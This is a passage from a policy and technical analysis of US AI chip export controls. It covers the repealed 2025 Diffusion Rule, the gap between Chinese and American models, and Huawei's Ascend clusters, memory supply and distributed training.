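BIS wrote inconsistent counting rules. It defined a country's allocation as the computing power installed there over the whole period to the end of 2027, but said it would measure progress by adding up the TPP it licensed in a given calendar year. Chips that a buyer lost, broke, moved or resold no longer counted as installed. That makes sense for broken chips, but a buyer who smuggled chips to China and reported them lost would have made room in the quota for more.

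Only inspection can catch that kind of fraud. Heim said that validated end users would have to account for their chips twice a year and that BIS could inspect their sites. He also described a technical check in which computers at known locations exchange signals with a chip's server and use the delay to estimate how far away it is. BIS had few staff for such work. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND who spoke on the same podcast, said that without a record of where all the chips had gone, searching for diverted ones was like looking for a needle in a haystack. He saw this as a reason for the rule, since worldwide licensing would create that record.

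Even a perfect count of chips would not show who was using them. Heim pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere. The rule addressed this only narrowly. For instance, buyers in allied countries had to promise not to rent customers from outside those countries enough computing power to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

### The arguments over the rule

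Industry objected immediately and publicly. In its press release, Nvidia complained that the rule would cover gaming chips, but Heim replied that only data-centre chips faced the new controls in the capped countries. The complaint about lost sales had more substance. Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis said on the podcast that Nvidia could not sell the same chips elsewhere, because Western countries were short of data centres to put them in. He expected companies with universal status to benefit enormously. Heim wondered how much of the protest reflected real losses and how much came from companies that saw a chance to get rid of the rule under the next president.

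In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, objected that 120 countries faced caps, including friends such as Israel, India and Singapore. It argued that American chip makers need worldwide sales to pay for their research, and that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese ones. It preferred controls on the machines that make chips.

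The argument about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short term, because China could not make enough AI chips for itself, let alone for 120 other countries. It was stronger in the long term, because a government planning its data centres for the next decade might prefer a supplier that did not cap its purchases. Harithas (2025) warned in a CSIS analysis, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, that capped countries might form their own "Third Way" bloc.

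The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) criticized the rule's aim, which it described as a two-tier world in which only the United States and selected allies could develop the most advanced AI. More accurate counting would not have answered this objection, because BIS had openly set its quotas to keep even approved companies in the capped countries about a generation behind.

The line between allies and others was also hard to defend diplomatically. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the allied list, which left Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, under the same quota as Saudi Arabia. BIS set a uniform default quota regardless of population or economic size, so India's was the same as Malta's, and left governments to negotiate for more.

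Defending the rule, BIS said that most trade would continue largely unimpeded and that people everywhere could still use American models over the internet. It also argued that releasing the technology in stages would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation of models. Heim pointed out that since 2023 companies had needed a separate licence for every shipment to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and that under the new rule a company like Microsoft could replace all of those with one universal authorisation. The rule could therefore have meant less paperwork for large American cloud companies in the Gulf, but it was a new restriction for buyers in Switzerland or India, who had previously needed no licence.

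### Why the quotas never took effect

Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. On May 13 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the eventual repeal, says the announcement followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

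The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026.

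The rule was repealed for political reasons. The Biden administration had imposed worldwide quotas days before handing over to a president who had not agreed to them, and it had offended countries whose cooperation it needed. The rule's technical faults played no visible part in the repeal, because the quotas never restricted a sale. BIS could easily have fixed some of these faults, for example by counting the H20 and capping exempt sales to each country. Finding a measure that covers both arithmetic and memory, or checking where millions of chips are, would have been much harder.

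Some of the thinking behind the rule survived. In May 2025, days before the administration stopped enforcing the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that officials might return to the rule's logic because smuggling moves from one country to another. In November 2026 BIS cited the risk of diversion when it imposed licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all of which had been under the 2025 quotas. Limits on total quantities also returned. The January 2026 rule for the H200 tied sales to China to 50% of American sales, and the November rule let a data centre provide Chinese companies with no more than 12 million TPP of computing power without a licence. Some analysts also proposed a cap on China's total computing power.

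## Chinese AI models built under the limits, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had released the first such models only four months earlier. The United States had by then been limiting chip sales to China for more than two years, and critics took R1 as proof that the limits did not work. Later Chinese models provide more evidence on whether they did.

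### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, it measures the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months up to December 2025. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and four months at its narrowest.

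The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body in the same department as BIS, uses a method from school examinations. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together:

Probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with American models that were two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, two of which use tasks that are wholly or partly secret, so developers could not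 easily train for them. CAISI had also fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier on hacking tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results on its own 70 hacking tasks. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed by six to ten months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models is a fair substitute for a newer comparison of Chinese and American models.

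| Tester | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking tasks | 4 |

A lag measured in months can understate how far behind a model is. The open-weight models that were four months behind were also 8 ECI points behind. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. The two estimates can differ because progress comes in jumps. Just after an American company moves far ahead, the previous American leader is only weeks out of date, so a Chinese model that matches it seems to be only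 weeks behind.

Assessments disagreed most about Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the two newest American models, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The AI newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months. But in a preliminary joint test of hacking ability, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found K3 well behind. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

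News reports often give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7% in April 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These percentages shrink when both models solve nearly every problem in a test. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were within three points of each other on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, but on CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

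Chinese models were probably about seven or eight months behind in 2025 and around four to six months behind by mid-2026, with a larger gap on unfamiliar tasks. The gap did not widen in those years, even with the limits in place.

### Why fewer chips can still produce a strong model

According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The American company xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released four months earlier. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute but scored only 2.4 points higher, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, xAI used about 12 times as much compute as Moonshot.

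Better training methods account for part of this. Researchers measure the improvement by how many times less compute a given result takes each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at two to six times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of three, so a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed about 1,000 in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of nine for the leading models, with a range of three to 40.

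In the earlier example, a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, performing 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A rival with 10,000 compliant H20s can perform about 4.6 × 10²⁴ in the same time, or 6.7 times fewer. The leading Chinese models of 2025 used close to that amount. If the compute needed to match the first company's model falls by a factor of g each year, the rival can match it after ln 6.7 ÷ ln g years.

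| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Months until the H20 cluster can match the model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 13 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 40 | 6 |

The uncertainty matters a great deal because the same handicap could set the rival back half a year or almost three years. The estimates differ partly because companies improved their methods and added compute at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that the gains from better methods depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, ten years of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the decade. If the newest methods also help most in the largest training runs, a company with fewer chips gains less from them. Chinese companies train far above that small scale,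 so their loss is probably modest.

The company with the H100s does not stand still, however. Suppose both companies use the same published methods, and both increase their training compute fivefold a year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figure for the largest runs. With efficiency gains of three times a year, the effective compute of each company grows 15-fold annually. The rival then stays behind by a fixed time:

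Lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(15)

A 6.7-fold handicap gives a lag of eight months. The lag can be small despite a large deficit in chips because the whole field is moving fast.

Chinese companies seem to have done somewhat better than this formula predicts. OpenAI used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, 16 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the formula predicts that the Chinese model would be a year behind. In December 2025 the oldest American model that no Chinese company had yet beaten was OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. The inputs are too rough for a four-month difference to mean much, but it has a plausible explanation.

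That explanation is distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments and the long training run, and the company distilling it gets worked examples of good reasoning for the price of the queries. Chip limits do not prevent this. American companies have tried to stop it themselves by detecting and blocking customers who collect answers in bulk. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

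Models also perform better when they use more computing to produce an answer. Alibaba released one version of its Qwen3 model in April 2025 and a version built for long reasoning in July. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both, yet the July version scored six points higher. Some of that gain came from better training, but reasoning models also use far more computing on each answer. Test scores therefore depend partly on the computing that the tester provides. AISI gave each model five attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt, and CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware that included Nvidia's B200, a chip Nvidia could not sell in China. These scores show what the weights can do on good hardware, but they are weak evidence of how many people DeepSeek could serve with its own hardware.

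### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers described chips or computing power as a constraint both before and after R1. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek published its V3.2 model in December 2025, it said the model knew less about the world than the best closed models because it had been trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote a great deal of computing power to research on its next models, while his own team used most of its supply to meet customers' demand.

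The most specific accounts come from unnamed people and date from November 2026, just after the new rule on foreign data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model of 750 billion weights that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

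Developers' complaints about chip shortages have been consistent with each other for more than two years. Developers have an interest in blaming chips when they fall behind, but companies hoping to raise money gain little from telling investors they are short of an essential input.

### Three readings of DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

People who look at this record have come to three different conclusions about the limits.

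One interpretation is that the limits failed. Fedasiuk claims that China has caught up, and the narrowing gap supports at least the weaker claim that the limits did not keep Chinese companies from building models close to the best. If the aim was to deny China any model with a given dangerous ability, a delay of half a year achieves little. But a small gap does not show that the limits had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3. If so, K3 is evidence both that the limits were easy to get around and that the restricted chips were worth having.

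Others think that the limits work with a delay, because chips last for years and a rule on sales affects only what a company can add to its stock. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it had trained on H800s. On this view, R1 relied on chips sold under the looser 2022 threshold, so it could not show whether the tighter 2023 rule worked. An existing stock quickly becomes less useful as competitors' training runs grow. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a cluster that was big enough for one in 2023 could supply a 25th of the computing power for one in 2025 and a 125th in 2026.

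This is a reasonable explanation of R1, but it implies that the gap between US and Chinese models should widen as the old chips fall behind, and the gap narrowed up to July 2026. Defenders of the theory can answer that H20s and rented chips kept refreshing the supply. That is true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any small gap can then be attributed to some source of chips that the limits didn't block.

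RAND researcher Lennart Heim argued in 2025 that the limits restrict the number of users and experiments more than the quality of the best single model. A company can nearly always gather enough chips for one important run. DeepSeek-V3 needed only 2,048, at a time when Chinese companies owned hundreds of thousands. They lack computing power for everything else. For example, a company with 20,000 chips might reserve 10,000 for its next flagship, the model that outsiders test. If export limits cut its total by 40%, to 12,000, and it still reserves 10,000 for the flagship, the number left for experiments and customers falls by 80%, from 10,000 to 2,000.

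Lin's description of Alibaba and the prospect of longer intervals at Moonshot both fit this well, but the evidence on prices fits less well. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. By April 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. A company badly short of chips for its customers would normally charge more. But a low price per answer does not mean that DeepSeek could supply many more answers at that price. Because the weights are public, foreign companies with better chips can also serve the model.

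Heim draws a testable distinction, and his reading fits the evidence best so far. It offers limited reassurance to a government that fears weapons designers or hackers using one very capable model. It matters more if national strength comes to depend on how many AI agents a country can run at once.

### Why the record cannot isolate the chip threshold

Each of these readings concerns export limits as a whole, and a per-chip threshold is only one part of them. To measure the threshold's effect, a researcher would need to know which chips a Chinese company used for a model and how it got them, but the mix is unknown for most models. It could include H800s bought before October 2023, H20s bought legally afterwards, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and Huawei processors. The threshold directly shaped the H20's design. It made smuggling and renting attractive but did not govern either, and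 it did not apply to Huawei's sales within China.

Investment is another confounder. According to The Next Web's account of the Stanford figures, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, so Chinese companies might have trained on far fewer chips than American ones even if Washington had never limited sales. It is also hard to compare models from before and after a given limit, because the limits changed often and a model typically appears many months after its developer bought the chips.

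November 2026 came closer to a natural experiment, because the United States suddenly restricted a source of computing power that some Chinese companies had relied on. But American AI companies were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes. One of The Business Times' sources said those defences were partly to blame for GLM-5.5's delay, which began before the restrictions. The effect of the restrictions may also reverse over time. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected them to hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own chips.

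Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be more informative than the national gap. All of them face roughly the same barriers to distillation, but some depended on foreign data centres while others had most of their chips at home. If the companies that depended on foreign data centres fall behind the others during 2027, lost computing power is the likely reason. If both groups slow down equally, the barriers to distillation probably mattered more.

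The three readings also lead to different predictions for that year. If the limits have simply failed, the quality of the best Chinese models and the pace of releases should not suffer much, even without rented chips. If the limits work with a delay, the best models should fall further behind on tasks that developers have not seen. If they mainly restrict scale, the gap between the best models should stay about the same, while Chinese releases become rarer, prices rise and companies ration access. To draw any conclusion about the threshold itself, researchers would also need at least one strong model whose developer can document using only chips below the limit, from the first experiments to the final run.

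## Large clusters built from weaker chips

Critics of per-chip limits say buyers can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them. How well this works depends mostly on how often the chips have to exchange data, which depends on how engineers divide the training among them.

### Dividing a training run

Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about 16 kilobytes as it passes between layers.

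If each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data, the groups exchange corrections for all 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes, once per training step. If each copy processes 500,000 tokens per step, that is 0.28 megabytes per token. Doubling the number of tokens each copy processes between exchanges halves the data exchanged per token.

Splitting the model across chips by layer needs even less traffic. Each chip sends the next chip 16 kilobytes per token and later receives a correction of the same size, for a total of 0.03 megabytes per token at each handover. The drawback is that chips sit idle some of the time, a problem DeepSeek reduced with DualPipe.

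Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer among chips, which then have to combine partial results about four times per layer, twice while processing the text and twice while working out the corrections. Over 80 layers, that comes to 5.2 megabytes of data per token, 160 times as much as one handover between layers, so this method needs the fastest links. The chips also can't continue until the results arrive, so even short delays add up.

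*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the networks between servers usually suit dividing the work by data or by layer. Tensor parallelism, and spreading a model's experts over many chips, require chips to exchange data often and with little delay, so many companies keep them inside a single server. This is harder with weaker chips, because engineers have to split a model over more of them to run one copy at the same speed, and an ordinary AI server holds only eight.

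### Why twice as many chips are not twice as fast

Suppose in each training step the chips compute for ten seconds and then spend one second exchanging corrections. If the company doubles the number of copies and keeps the total text per step the same, the computing takes five seconds but the exchange still takes one. The step falls from 11 seconds to six, so twice as many chips are 1.83 times as fast. With four times as many chips, the step takes 3.5 seconds, which is only 3.1 times as fast.

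The company could instead keep all the chips busy by giving the extra copies more text per step. But beyond a certain amount, more text barely improves each correction, so most of the extra computing is wasted.

Failures are also more frequent in larger clusters, and one broken chip or cable can stop the whole run. The table compares three clusters with the same total TPP, about 158 million. It assumes that each interruption sets the run back ten minutes and that each chip, with its share of the server and network, causes one interruption per 50,000 hours of running. That is roughly the rate Meta reported for training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s.

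| | H100 | Ascend 910C | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 13,200 | 66,800 |
| Power (megawatts) | 13 | 19 | 65 |
| Optical transceivers | 60,000 | 237,000 | 401,000 |
| Running time between interruptions | 5 hours | 3.8 hours | 45 minutes |
| Time lost to interruptions | 3% | 4% | 18% |
| Utilisation while running | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Useful speed (H100 cluster = 100) | 100 | 74 | 63 |

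Optical transceivers convert electrical signals to light and back at each end of a fibre. The H100 and H20 figures are based on three layers of switches connected entirely by fibre. The Ascend figures for power and transceivers are scaled up from Huawei's CloudMatrix system, and the power figure includes switches, unlike those for the H100 and H20. Huawei reported the Ascend's 30% utilisation for a training run on about 6,000 of its chips, according to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The H20's 30% is an assumption and may be too low, because each H20 has the same links as an H100 but much less computing capacity to keep supplied with data. At 40%, the H20 cluster would reach 85% of the H100 cluster's useful speed.

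On these assumptions, a buyer could match the 10,000 H100s with weaker chips, but would need about 18,000 Ascends or 121,000 H20s. Doubling the H20 cluster would increase its useful speed by only 69%, because it would stop for repairs twice as often. Engineering measures such as keeping spare servers running and saving the model's state more often can recover part of this loss.

### CloudMatrix 384

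Huawei has tried to make up for its weaker chips by connecting far more of them with fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384, released in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches.

In the network described by Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, each of the 48 servers holds eight Ascends and seven switch chips. The switch chips connect to 112 more switches in the four network racks, and each of those 112 switches has 48 ports, one for every server. The network has enough capacity for all the chips to send data at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that the extra delay is under a millionth of a second. Engineers can therefore use tensor parallelism or spread experts across hundreds of chips, which DeepSeek could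 not do efficiently on its H800s.

Nvidia's closest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips joined by copper cables. The comparison below draws on *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). The two systems' speeds and Huawei's power use come from *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* (heise online).

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
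| Dense 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 560 | about 137 |
| Power per petaflop (kilowatts) | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Huawei's system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 rack, and each chip is about a third as fast as Nvidia's. The system is 1.7 times as fast as the rack and uses four times as much power, but it is faster only in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format, which Huawei's 910C chip has no hardware for. Nvidia's rack runs twice as fast in that format as in 16-bit, at about 360 petaflops, so it is faster for companies that train as DeepSeek does.

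The network is expensive too. A CloudMatrix contains 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 H100s but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the transceivers and the two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia could drop the design because it had stronger chips.

Huawei's system performs well at serving models. Running DeepSeek-R1, it generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip with less than 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens. Zuo and colleagues report that this is more output per unit of arithmetic speed than published results for the H100 and H800. That measure favours the 910C, because generating text depends mostly on memory and that chip has about 26% more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic speed than an H100. The system could also keep the delay below 15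 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens per second for each user, though output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. This shorter delay is better evidence of what the network contributes, because DeepSeek's engineers had calculated 15 milliseconds as the theoretical minimum for chips that exchange data over InfiniBand.

### The Ascend 950 and larger systems

Huawei's flagship chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than the 910C, at about 8,000 compared with 12,000. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies from 665 to about 400 square millimetres because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces too many defects on large ones. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies.

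Huawei's 950 chip supports 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and comes in two versions. The 950PR, for processing prompts, has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The 950DT, for generating text, has 4 terabytes per second but needs scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the last quarter of 2026. In 8-bit arithmetic, both versions are about half as fast as the H100, a chip from 2022.

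Quality also varies from chip to chip. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many versions of the 950 with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. In synchronous training, every chip waits for the slowest, so a buyer has to sort the chips by version or run the whole cluster at the speed of the slowest version.

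Huawei again compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026, holds 8,192 chips. Notebookcheck reports that it takes up about 1,000 square metres and has a total 8-bit speed of 8,000 petaflops. About 4,000 H100s would have the same total speed. A version with 15,488 chips is due in 2027.

The SuperPoD's network is less uniform than CloudMatrix's. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system, and connections between more distant chips have less bandwidth and are busier. Software therefore has to keep heavy traffic between nearby chips. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, and the company does not publish how much reaches a distant chip. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best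 with Nvidia, but found too few results from real workloads to conclude that these systems make up for their weaker chips.

### Training on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's experience shows how much depends on software. In 2025 it reportedly tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software was much less mature than Nvidia's. Bugs can disrupt training far more easily than serving, because training requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks, while a server that crashes when answering users can be replaced by others.

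DeepSeek had more success using Huawei's chips to run finished models. It has served its models on 910Cs by converting the weights to 8-bit integers, and it adapted V4, released in April 2026, to the Ascend range. In a leaked talk with investors that July, its founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving, but estimates Nvidia's advantage in large training runs at eight to ten times. He calculates that 16,000 chips could plausibly meet DeepSeek's current user demand and do much of the work that follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

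Reuters reported that DeepSeek also used Ascends for part of V4's training, but neither company said which part. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning a smaller V4 model on 128 Ascend 910Cs. The run completed all 800 steps without an error, which is evidence of progress, but the cluster was too small to test for the problems that stopped R2.

In a much larger test, the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* page says that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and that the company never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Meituan did not name the chips, but said they had less memory than an H800. Cunningham concludes that they were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar.

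He estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations and 33 days. About 8,900 H100s at 40% utilisation could have done the same work in the same time, so Meituan needed between five and six weaker chips to replace each H100. It also had to divide the work in six ways and design the model around its chips' small memories. LongCat is a competent model but not a leading one, though its training compute was nearly three times DeepSeek-V3's. By 2026, therefore, a Chinese company could complete a large training run on domestic chips much weaker than the H100.

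### How large is China's largest cluster?

Huawei's data centres give one indication of how far it has taken aggregation. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of the company's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

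The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with the combined arithmetic speed of 81,000 H100s (uncertainty range 36,000 to 141,000). Of the other Chinese sites examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

If one company used all of Horinger for 90 days at 30% utilisation, it could still perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the estimate for GPT-5. But Huawei probably shares the site among many customers, and Chinese developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

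CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them for one laboratory to match American laboratories. It estimated that China could already assemble 100,000 chips in one cluster, the size of the largest American training runs at the time. Horinger supports that claim about the number of chips, but the largest data centres have since grown. In August 2024, the largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, a level Huawei reached two years later. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

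Electricity does not constrain Huawei. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's chips and other computing equipment use 170 megawatts and that the site cost $6.4 billion to build. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the equipment's electricity costs about $120 million a year, or 2% of the construction cost. Huawei's inefficient chips would be a bigger problem in a country short of power, but China has plenty.

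### The limit on supply

Huawei's larger problem is making enough chips. McGuire compared its total output with Nvidia's by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by their TPP. Even on the generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output came to 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's in those years. By 2027 it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs, against nearly 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

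Other estimates of Huawei's chip count differ but give much the same ratio. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Colossus 2 alone has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, more than Huawei's expected production for the year. Huawei has postponed sales of its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

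The main shortage is memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will suffice for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half will use slower memory, and nearly all the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

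Smuggled HBM would raise Huawei's output, but only to a limited extent. Patel and colleagues describe how traders used the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. A contractor attached Samsung HBM to a cheap logic die, apparently with weak solder so that buyers in China could easily remove the memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, a trade worth more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

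### Can distant data centres work as one?

A company that cannot fit enough chips at one site can spread a training run across several. Google did this for Gemini 1.0, and Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* suggests that others may follow because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest clusters.

Distance rules out some ways of dividing the work. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre. If two sites that far apart each hold a complete copy of a model, they exchange corrections once per step, and the delay is small compared with a step of several seconds. If they instead use tensor parallelism to split each layer of Llama 3 70B between them, they must make about 320 exchanges per batch, and the delays alone add 3.2 seconds.

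The volume of data is harder to deal with. Corrections for a model the size of LongCat-2.0 take up 3.2 terabytes, and sending them over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection takes 64 seconds. The company can lease more fibre or exchange corrections less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In DeepMind's tests with eight groups, it reduced communication by a factor of 500 without making the model worse, but those models were tiny by commercial standards. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on three continents, using about a sixtieth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

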